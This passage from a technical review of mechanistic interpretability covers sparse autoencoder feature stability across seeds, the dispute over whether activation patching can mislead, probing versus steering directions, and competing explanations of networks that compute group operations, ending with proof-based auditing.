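Unstable features also tend to track spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often track phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 correctly identified a feature's group from its description alone 88% of the time.

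With more training, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion words and word fragments. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed, although many feature descriptions still scored well. Reappearance across seeds is therefore better than description scores at distinguishing a trained network from a random one.

### Unstable features in a stable subspace

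An unstable feature might be noise, or it might be one of many equally good ways to describe something real, like a direction in the evenly filled plane. To distinguish these possibilities, Gerasimov and colleagues compared the subspaces that the unstable features of different SAEs span. The main directions of one SAE's subspace captured nearly as much of the variation among another SAE's unstable features as the second SAE's own main directions did.

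A synthetic test on 32-dimensional data built from 100 known features shows how this can happen. Twenty of the features lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the features learned in their place spanned a similar subspace across seeds.

GPT-2 is a less clear case. Its unstable features have an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions they fill) of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768. Any two subspaces that large overlap heavily, so the recurrence of such a subspace across seeds is much weaker evidence than the recurrence of a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues claim only that ambiguity within a shared subspace is one way instability can arise, and that it need not explain every unstable feature.

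### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the most optimistic account of SAEs in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M, called atoms, and that every combination of K atoms occurs in sufficiently varied strengths. Their first theorem is that only one dictionary of that size and sparsity can then represent the activations. Any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K features for some input. By analogy, a vocabulary that has a word for "tree beside a pavement" but none for "tree" is smaller, but it needs more words to describe a tree in a field.

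The theorem does not apply to the blue square example, because no shape is both red and blue and so some combinations of features never occur. Nine merged features can therefore describe the data with fewer active features than six separate ones without contradicting the theorem. Real text surely has many properties that exclude each other or always occur together, so the assumption about combinations is the weakest part of the theory.

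A second theorem predicts that an SAE too small to hold every atom will still find the most common ones, so features of small SAEs should also appear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. About 70% of the features in 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in each of five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 features.

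They also found that an SAE with 512 features had one feature for words beginning with "a". At 2,048 features, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced it, and none covered the whole family. At 131,072, the general feature was back alongside the specific ones. When the researchers let the smaller SAEs use more features per input, the general feature no longer went missing at intermediate sizes. Some of the splitting that Leask and colleagues describe may therefore result from enforcing too much sparsity, though nobody has repeated this test on their SAEs.

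The comparison between seeds, which covers only the Gemini model, is less favourable to the theory. Two SAEs trained with different seeds shared 92% of their features when each had 512, 87% when each had 4,096, and 55% when each had 32,768. The number of shared features still grew, from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. The percentage could fall even if larger SAEs find more atoms, provided they also fill the remaining space with directions that depend on the seed.

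### Why the percentages differ

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, report less than 2% overlap between seeds for standard SAEs on the small language model Pythia-70M. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, report 1–2% overlap for small networks trained to solve equations from physics.

| Study | Network | Features | Vectors that must match | Shared |
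|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 4,096 | Decoder | 87% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder | 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 32,768 | Decoder | 55% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Encoder and decoder | under 2% |
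| Patil and colleagues | Physics networks | 512 | Decoder | 1–2% |

The table includes GPT-2's mean reappearance rate, 75%, because it equals the average share of the anchor's features that have a match in one other SAE.

The matching rule alone can greatly change the result. For one set of SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, Jedryszek and Crook found that 48% of features had a match by decoder direction, but only 1.7% met a stricter rule that includes the encoder. The choice of rule probably explains less of the low figures for Llama and Pythia-160M, because Paulo and Belrose found that encoder and decoder similarities mostly rose and fell together. Requiring one-to-one pairs seems to make little difference, since Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same result with and without that requirement, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

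Larger dictionaries usually share a smaller percentage of their features across seeds, but not always. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the dictionary to 65,536 features, the proportion of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In GPT-2, under 1% of features were unstable in SAEs of the older ReLU design, compared with about 10% in TopK SAEs, but the ReLU SAEs captured 83–86% of the variance in the activations instead of 89%.

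The older design does not guarantee that dictionaries from different seeds will agree. Patil and colleagues used it on the physics networks and found almost no agreement. Their SAEs had 77 to 141 features active at once for a layer of only 128 neurons, so sparsity did little to restrict the dictionary. The networks' only inputs were a position and a time, so the activations probably formed a smooth surface, which is closer to the evenly filled circle than to the three arms.

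### Combining several runs

Changing the training can make dictionaries more stable. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights, which raised the fraction of shared features on Pythia-70M from under 2% to about 35%. However, this percentage counts only features still in use, and in one of these SAEs the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 in use. The number of shared features rose from at most 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not test this by training a small SAE without the penalty.

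Pooling combines trained SAEs without changing how they are trained. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of several SAEs and dropped any that had a similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool. They ranked the rest by how often they reappeared, used the top 16,384 as the starting dictionary of a new SAE, and trained it briefly. A modest number of source SAEs was enough for stable features to dominate.

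The rise in stability is partly built in, since the features were selected for it. The new SAE also copied activations almost as well as a normal one, which the selection did not guarantee. Its feature descriptions scored slightly higher (0.85 against 0.82), and a single feature was slightly better at predicting a given concept. It did a little worse on two tests that delete features to remove a concept. After the same brief training, an SAE that started from the least common features copied activations worse than one that started from random weights.

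Gerasimov and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work by Gadgil and colleagues (2025), who combined SAEs without selecting for stability. Keeping every feature is useful for coverage, because a single SAE would probably miss features like the one for Supreme Court citations. Selecting only features that reappear across runs is better for a researcher who wants to report a finding that others can reproduce. Neither approach corrects an error that every run shares. If the loss rewards a "blue square" feature, it does so with every seed, so the merged feature will look stable.

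### Single features, groups or subspaces

For about half of the dictionary in the GPT-2 experiment, individual directions recur reliably enough to treat as reproducible. They may still be active on different inputs from run to run. In the standard SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, matched features had an average similarity of 0.81, but two runs agreed on only 40% of the features active for an input.

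For families of related features, the reverse can hold. Suppose "animal" is active whenever "dog" is, with directions a and d and entries x and y. Then

xa + yd = (x + λy)a + y(d − λa)

for any positive λ. The right-hand side has a different direction for "dog" and a larger entry for "animal", but it gives the same sum with the same number of active features. Peng and colleagues point out that both versions are active on exactly the same inputs. A rule based on the angle between directions could miss the match, while a comparison of when the features are active would find it. What the data determine here is the plane that the two features span and the inputs to which each responds.

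When only a subspace recurs, it may contain no individual features, as with the evenly filled circle, or it may contain features that the SAE failed to separate. The synthetic data had 20 real features in the plane that the SAE failed to separate. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them by taking inputs with one active unstable feature, adding the part of each input that the SAE failed to reconstruct back to that feature's direction, and clustering the results. This method relied on knowing how many features to look for, and nobody knows that number for GPT-2.

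## One concept read, patched and steered

A sparse autoencoder proposes thousands of directions at once, but researchers who care about a single concept can look for its direction directly. They can train a probe to read the concept, search for a direction whose patching changes the output as predicted, or look for the direction that steers the model best. These three methods often find different directions, though they should all find the same one if the model stored the concept along a single direction and used that direction to compute its output.

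### A patch that works through an unused pathway

To patch along a direction v of length 1, researchers measure how far the activations on two inputs extend along v, then change one to match the other:

patched activation = base activation + (p_source − p_base) v,

where p is the distance along v. The patch can change the output as predicted only if v has two properties. The activations must differ along v between the two inputs, and later parts of the network must respond to changes along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a direction can get these properties from two unrelated places.

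Their example is a network that takes a number x and returns it. Its three hidden units have the activations (x, 0, x), and its output weights are (0, 2, 1). The first unit copies the input, but its output weight is 0, so it has no effect. The second unit could affect the output, but its activation is always 0. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Let v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which points equally along the first two units. The distances along v are 1/√2 for the base and 5/√2 for the source. Patching adds their difference, 4/√2, times v to the base activations, which raises each of the first two units by 2. The patched activations are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

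| What we patch | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units, both replaced | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the direction v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along v has the same effect on the output as patching the third unit, although v does not involve the third unit. Replacing the entire values of the first two units does not change the output. The patch along v works because it uses variation in the first unit to push the second to a value it never takes in an ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues call the second unit's direction dormant and the first unit's direction causally disconnected. Parasite features arise in much the same way, and both effects can occur even when the alignment map's power is limited.

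### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. The heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name are in layers 7 and 8, and their output mainly indicates whether that name came first or second. The layer 8 MLP lies between these heads and the name movers, but earlier work had found that it contributes little. This MLP has 3,072 hidden activations and writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden layer affect nothing later.

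The researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it gives the output a candidate algorithm predicts. They ran it in the MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. They then repeated each patch using only the part of the direction that later components can read. Every part of the residual stream can be read by at least one later head, so there they kept only the part the name movers read.

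| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Only the readable part of that direction | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| All activations at that place | −8% (0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

The main figures show the average fall in the logit difference between the two names. A fall of more than 100% means the patch tended to reverse the model's preference. The figures in brackets show the share of answers that changed.

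The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. The researchers also calculated, without a search, which direction would most strongly shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity to the direction found by the search was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, so two quite different methods gave similar directions.

Removing the unreadable part of the MLP direction eliminates most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP makes the model slightly more confident in its original answer. After the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones, it was still possible to find a direction there, and its effect was even stronger. This is the best evidence against the MLP direction, because it means the patch doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

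They found the same pattern, but stronger, for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. This may explain why Hase and colleagues (2023) could edit a fact by changing an MLP's weights even in layers that did not seem to store it. If the edit works through a dormant pathway, its success is not evidence of where the model stored the fact.

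### What the two sides dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that keeping only the part of a direction that affects the output is a bad test, since even the third unit fails it in the three-unit network. The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does affect it. By their calculation, patching along the second part alone moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

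That figure is right only if the readable part keeps its reduced length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and once we rescale the readable part to that length, the patch moves the output all the way to 5. But the same happens with the supposedly illusory direction, because the network has a single output and so the readable part of every direction lies along (0, 2, 1). The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, and Wu and colleagues are right to distrust it here, though not for the reason they give. In GPT-2 the MLP outputs 768 numbers, so different directions can have different readable parts and the test can be informative.

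They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Their own search gave similar results, with interventions changing about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and they interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can halve when the probability of the right name falls only from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the answer, so an intervention on one of them matters if it removes nearly half of the model's preference, even if few answers change.

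Wu and colleagues object that, in the experiment on facts, each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. The criticism is fair but does not apply to the name task, where the test sentences used new names and templates. Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The conference version reports that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

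The two sides mostly agree about what patching does to these networks but disagree about what an explanation should describe. Wu and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it lets researchers predict and control the model under interventions. On that view, finding a direction that reliably changes the output reveals something about the network, even if the direction depends on a normally inactive pathway. Makelov and colleagues want an explanation to identify the variables the model uses in ordinary runs.

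The three-unit network shows why more arithmetic would not settle this. Let a be the sum of the first two units and b the first minus the second. The output is then

a − b + (third unit),

which on an ordinary run is x − x + x. Described this way, the network holds three copies of x, two of which cancel, and patching along v replaces one of them. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the output becomes 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Both papers acknowledge that this description is available.

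Makelov and colleagues still think it unlikely that GPT-2's MLP holds two signals that cancel. Near-perfect cancellation should be rare, yet their argument implies that a direction like this exists in almost every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Together with the result for random weights, this makes a good case that the MLP plays no real part in the task. That may not matter to someone who only wants to change the output, but it means that removing the MLP would not stop GPT-2 from using the order of the names.

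### The best probe and the best steering direction

Probing and steering can favour different directions even when neither result is mistaken. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is c + n, where c is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and n measures something unrelated, such as the text's formality. The second is n alone. On average, true and false statements differ only in the first number, so the difference between their means points along (1, 0). The best probe points along (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first recovers c exactly. Steering along the probe's direction would also change the second number and disturb whatever the model does with formality.

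Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

Here Δμ is the difference between the means, Σ describes how activations vary among texts with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. In the two-number example, if n has a variance of 1, w(λ) points along (1 + λ, −1). As λ grows from zero, w(λ) turns from the probe's direction toward that of the mean difference.

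They studied truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For probing, they measured how often a text with the concept scored higher than one without it. For steering, they measured how far the model's preference moved towards true answers or positive words. Stronger steering usually has a larger effect but also does more damage, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same amount.

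In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. The best probes ranked texts correctly 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference, but for truthfulness the best probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. Across ten depths in each model, the best steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best probes in 59 of 60 cases.

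The result for sentiment is less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27–56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering, so part of it probably came from comparing different kinds of text. The study also used probes calculated from a formula, and probes trained in the usual way might behave somewhat differently.

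Sadeghi and Becker then carried directions from one model to another, using linear maps fitted to neutral text. The probes kept 81–91% of their advantage over chance, while the mean differences had 44–93% as much steering effect as the target model's own. The steering share was lower than the probing share in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the twelve were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The models may be more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but some of the loss may come from the maps.

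Neither measure shows that a model uses either direction in ordinary runs.

### Steering one concept and moving others

Even a direction that tracks only one concept can change several. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labelled by voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They then trained SAEs of several designs on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

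By the usual correlational measures, the features separated the concepts well. Most features were informative about only one concept, although it generally took about ten features to capture a concept fully. The researchers then took the feature that correlated best with each concept, set it to five times its highest normal value, and measured the effect on every concept with probes on the model's final layer. They defined selectivity as

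effect on the intended concept / total effect on the other concepts.

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the SAE design and how strongly the concepts were correlated in the training data. A score of 0.25 means the unintended effects together were four times as large as the intended one. They were spread over several concepts, so each was usually smaller than the intended effect. A few features scored much higher, up to 1.29.

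Interference between features does not explain this. Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, and each feature moved several concepts by itself.

The probes on the final layer detect what the model encodes there, which may differ from what it would write. Five times a feature's highest normal value is also a strong intervention, and a weaker one might have different side effects. Still, the experiment shows that a feature that responds to one concept doesn't necessarily control only that concept. Mueller and colleagues cite a possible reason from Arad and colleagues (2025), who found that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output.

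### Features that people can read but that steer weakly

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured how often a feature works for reading a concept but not for steering, or the reverse. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on CLIP, a network that turns images into vectors. They gave each feature a label and a readability score based on the images that activate it. They then activated the feature while a language model processed a blank white image, prompted the model to name the image's content in one word, and compared the answer with the label.

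| | Steers weakly | Steers strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to read | 36.26% | 25.03% |
| Easy to read | 19.87% | 18.84% |

Among readable features, 49% steered strongly, compared with 41% of the others, so readability was a poor guide to steering. The percentages mean little by themselves because Kulkarni and colleagues set each cut-off at the average score. A feature that steered consistently towards something its label doesn't describe would also count as weak in this test.

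AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, suggested that SAE features steer language models worse than simple baselines do. Better labels may close much of that gap, at least for some features. Jørgensen and Hansen repeated the test in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), using Gemma-2-9b and features they had labelled by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts. For several topics, the features steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though not as well as asking for the topic in a prompt. They chose features partly by how strongly each one affects the output, but performance fell only modestly when they chose solely by how well features matched their labels.

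This is compatible with the figures for CLIP, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best matches for each topic and tuned the steering strength for every feature, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues scored the entire dictionary. The best-labelled features can steer well even if most readable features do not. AxBench also checks whether the text is fluent and follows the instruction, but not whether other concepts changed, so these features might have side effects like those Mueller and colleagues found.

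### Different questions or a wrong answer

When two methods give different directions for the same concept, it may be because they test different things. Researchers probe to learn whether the model encodes the concept, patch to learn whether it uses the concept, and steer to learn whether they can change it. Alternatively, one of the methods may have given a wrong result for what it tests.

Researchers can tell these apart by applying all three of the following measurements to each method's direction, using the same texts and layer.

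| Claim | Measurement | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model encodes the concept here | Read the concept from the direction on new texts | A network with random weights does as well |
| The model uses it here | Patch all the activations at this place, then only the readable part of the direction | Either patch has almost no effect |
| Someone can change it here | Add the direction and track this concept and others | A random direction with the same side effect does as well |

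The methods do not conflict if each direction passes the measurement for the claim that researchers based on it. For example, one of the two directions for truthfulness is better for reading the concept, and the other is better for changing it. If a direction fails the measurement for its own claim, the claim is probably wrong, even if the direction passes another measurement. For instance, the MLP direction in GPT-2 can shift the model's preference, but it fails as evidence that the model uses the MLP to keep track of the names, while the direction in the residual stream passes.

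Measuring whether the network uses a direction can also lead researchers to reject a true claim. Backup heads may hide the effect of a patch, and two real signals may cancel when researchers patch the whole component. To check for cancellation, researchers can look for ordinary texts on which the readable part of the direction varies with the concept. Such texts would be evidence that the pathway is not dormant. This check does not settle the case of the three-unit network, where the readable part of every direction varies with x because the third unit does. The choice between the two descriptions of that network, as with the hand-built XOR network, depends on which combinations of units we accept as variables.

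## Two conflicting accounts of networks that compute group operations

Researchers can also reach conflicting explanations when they ask the same question about the same kind of network. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that small networks trained to compute group operations multiply matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same architecture and task but concluded that the networks sort their inputs into sets called cosets. Both papers passed peer review. A third paper later showed that each had described part of the same mechanism.

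### Combining two shuffles

A shuffle of three objects moves the object in each position to a new position or leaves it where it is. There are six shuffles, including the one that changes nothing. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second.

Suppose the first shuffle swaps positions 1 and 2, and the second swaps positions 2 and 3. The object in position 1 moves to 2 and then to 3. The object in 2 ends up in 1, and the object in 3 ends up in 2. If we do the swaps in the opposite order, the object in position 1 ends up in 2 instead, so the order matters. The six shuffles form a group, which is a set of operations where combining any two gives an operation in the set and every operation can be undone by one in the set.

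Both papers focused on larger groups, especially the group of 120 shuffles of five objects, which make 14,400 ordered pairs. The networks have one hidden layer. Each neuron adds a number that depends on the first shuffle to a number that depends on the second, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The network scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs.

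### The first account: matrices

A matrix representation assigns a matrix to every shuffle so that combining shuffles corresponds to multiplying their matrices. (The word has a different meaning in "a network's representation of its input".) For example, we can treat three objects as the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every shuffle is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which we can write as a 2 × 2 matrix. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same group to introduce the idea. This group also has two simpler representations, which use single numbers. One assigns 1 to every shuffle, and the other, called the sign, assigns 1 to rotations and −1 to reflections. All three representations are irreducible, meaning we cannot break them down into smaller ones.

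According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network works in three steps:

1. The input weights convert the two shuffles into matrices.
2. The neurons multiply these to get the matrix of the combined shuffle.
3. For each candidate answer, the output weights multiply this matrix by the inverse of the candidate's matrix and add up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum is called the trace.

For the right answer, step 3 gives the identity matrix, whose trace is 2. For a wrong answer, it gives either a reflection, whose trace is 0, or a rotation, whose trace is −1. The right answer therefore gets the highest score.

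Their evidence covered every stage of the network's computation. In a network that combines shuffles of five objects, the traces from two matrix representations, the sign and a four-dimensional one called the standard representation, explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. The input weights consisted almost entirely of the same two representations, and the researchers could recover the combined shuffle's matrices from the neurons almost exactly. Deleting the combined shuffle's standard matrix from the neurons made the network worse than guessing, while deleting parts that play no role in their account made no difference. They found similar patterns for six other groups and in transformers. They did not explain how neurons that only add two numbers and cut off negative totals could multiply matrices.

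### The second account: cosets

The shuffles that leave position 1 alone form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives a shuffle that also does. This subgroup has two members, the shuffle that changes nothing and the swap of 2 and 3. Following each member with the same further shuffle gives a coset. For example, following both with the swap of 1 and 2 gives the two shuffles that send position 1 to position 2. The three cosets of this subgroup therefore sort the six shuffles by where they send position 1. If we instead start from the subgroup that leaves position 3 alone and do the further shuffle first, the cosets sort the shuffles by which position they send to position 3.

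A neuron can use these two sortings to check whether the combined shuffle sends position 1 to position 3. The object has to pass through some middle position, and the neuron adds one number from each column:

| Middle position | If the first shuffle sends 1 here, add | If the second shuffle sends this position to 3, add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 |

The total is zero exactly when both numbers come from the same row, which means the combined shuffle sends 1 to 3. In the example, both come from the second row. With the swaps in the opposite order, the total is 2 + 2 = 4, so the neuron is active.

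An active neuron raises the score of every answer that does not send 1 to 3. The network also needs neurons with the signs reversed, because a neuron gives the same output for a negative total as for zero. If it has both kinds for all nine combinations of starting and final position, only the right answer gets every increase.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on shuffles of five objects and 100 on shuffles of six. For each neuron, they looked for a subgroup whose cosets explained the neuron's input, using the ratio

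C = (sum of the variances within each coset) / (total variance).

They found a subgroup with a ratio below 1 for over 99.2% of neurons, and for most of these the ratio was below one in a million. Even for five objects there were 156 subgroups to choose from, so a search could find a ratio just below 1 by chance, but it could not plausibly find such tiny ratios that way. Removing the neurons that did not fit any subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

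They also tested the account by intervening on the networks. Reversing the sign of both numbers that a neuron adds should do little harm, because totals of zero stay at zero, while reversing only one should ruin the calculation. Accuracy was 100% with both signs reversed and 0% with only one reversed. Replacing the cut-off at zero with an absolute value, which lets neurons respond to negative totals too, made the networks' errors even smaller.

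### Why neither set of evidence was decisive

Stander and colleagues could not find the matrices in the weights, except for the sign, and found no evidence of matrix multiplication. They argued that the scores resemble traces only because the network in effect counts how many cosets each candidate shares with the right answer. The three-object example shows how closely traces and coset counts are related, since a candidate shares a coset with the right answer for each position that both send to the same place.

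| Candidate | Trace | Positions sent to the same place as in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 2 | 3 |
| Each of the three swaps | 0 | 1 |
| Each of the other two shuffles | −1 | 0 |

The trace is always one less than the count, so we can't tell from the scores which of the two the network computes. The same is true of the standard representation for five objects.

Recovering the matrices from the neurons does not settle which account is correct either. The answers to the nine questions about where each position goes form a table of 0s and 1s, and every entry of the triangle matrix is a weighted sum of the entries in this table. Researchers could therefore also recover the matrix from a network that only tracked cosets.

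The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was also weak evidence for it. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, where the count returns to 0 after 52. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so its cosets don't help with the calculation. Yet reversing both signs left accuracy at 99.7%, reversing one reduced it to 0%, and using the absolute value again reduced the error.

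A looser version of the account might still apply to such networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks trained on modular addition learn "approximate cosets", of which exact cosets are a special case.

### A mechanism with both properties

The explanation that Wu and colleagues propose accounts for both sets of observations. We can place the triangle so that its corners have heights of 2, 0 and −2, the numbers in the neuron's table above. For the first shuffle, the neuron then adds the height of the corner to which that shuffle sends corner 1. This height is a weighted sum of the entries in the shuffle's matrix, which is why Chughtai and colleagues found matrix representations. It also depends only on where corner 1 lands, which is why Stander and colleagues found cosets.

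The triangle's corners form what Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ only rearrange. For the standard representation of five objects, the smallest useful ρ-set is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input must have this ρ-set form if it is both a weighted sum of one irreducible representation's entries and constant on cosets; neither property alone is enough.

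They also found how the neurons work together. The network has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in the ρ-set, and all of these neurons measure height along the same direction. Each neuron's output weights depend on its pair of vectors. This fills a gap in each earlier account, since the coset account did not specify which numbers the neurons should add and the matrix account did not explain the multiplication. The neurons can compare heights instead of multiplying matrices.

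The new account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one, a result that had puzzled the researchers. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a full set of pairs takes 25 of the network's 128 neurons in the first case and 100 in the second.

Later theory supports part of this picture. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, prove that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation and aligns its input and output weights as Wu and colleagues observed. The proof covers networks that square each neuron's total input, train on every pair of inputs and start with very small outputs. It does not show that the vectors form a ρ-set, so it does not explain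 the cosets.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by writing a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy, as a percentage. The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, but the minimum will then usually be low.

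One can always find the exact accuracy by running the network on every input, but this is slow. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high percentage with less computation. For the group networks, the program works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate its margin M, the smallest lead that the right answer has over any other.
3. For each pair of shuffles x and y, calculate L(x, y), the most by which the differences between the real and idealised weights could reduce that lead.
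4. Count the pairs for which M is greater than L(x, y). Their share is the guaranteed accuracy.

For example, if the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network and the differences between the two networks can reduce that lead by at most 7, the real network must also give the right answer.

The ρ-set explanation reduces the computation in step 2. In a network that matches it exactly, a candidate's score depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, so the margin is the same for every pair and the program needs to check only one. With m neurons and a group of size |G|, the program takes time proportional to m|G|², compared with m|G|³ for running the network on every pair.

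### How tight the bounds were

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on shuffles of five objects. The average results were as follows.

| Basis of the guarantee | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |

The average for ρ-sets combines very different results, since the guarantee was at least 95% for 45% of the networks but 0% for about half. When the researchers inspected the failures, many did not fit the explanation. In some, the neurons measured height along different directions, and in others some pairs of vectors were missing. These problems affected 45% of all the networks, and the average guarantee among the rest was 91.7%. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers identified the problems by looking at networks with poor guarantees, but both problems are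 visible in the weights and do not depend on the guarantee.

The explanation covered fewer networks for some other groups. The same problems affected 48% of networks for shuffles of four objects, and 78% for the 60 shuffles of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps. Attempts to prove a useful bound on the loss, which also reflects how confident the network is, failed even for the main group.

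The times don't include the work of finding the explanation. One step was unreliable, so the researchers ran it repeatedly and kept the explanation that gave the highest bound. Every bound is a valid guarantee however the researchers found the explanation, whereas choosing the best of several runs would inflate the score on most measures of faithfulness.

All 100 networks had both of the properties that the earlier papers described, so the 0% bound for cosets does not mean that the networks lack cosets. The bound has to cover the worst case for anything an explanation leaves unspecified, and the coset account leaves a lot unspecified. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their program may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A high bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is weak evidence against it. With the interventions, a failure was strong evidence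 against an explanation, but a success was weak evidence for it.

Chughtai and colleagues offered four lines of evidence, and Stander and colleagues had variance ratios, ablations and interventions, but most of these results were compatible with both accounts. Counting the methods behind each account would therefore not have resolved the conflict. Researchers made progress by examining how much of the network's accuracy each explanation could guarantee. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with this case to argue for organised auditing of interpretability research.

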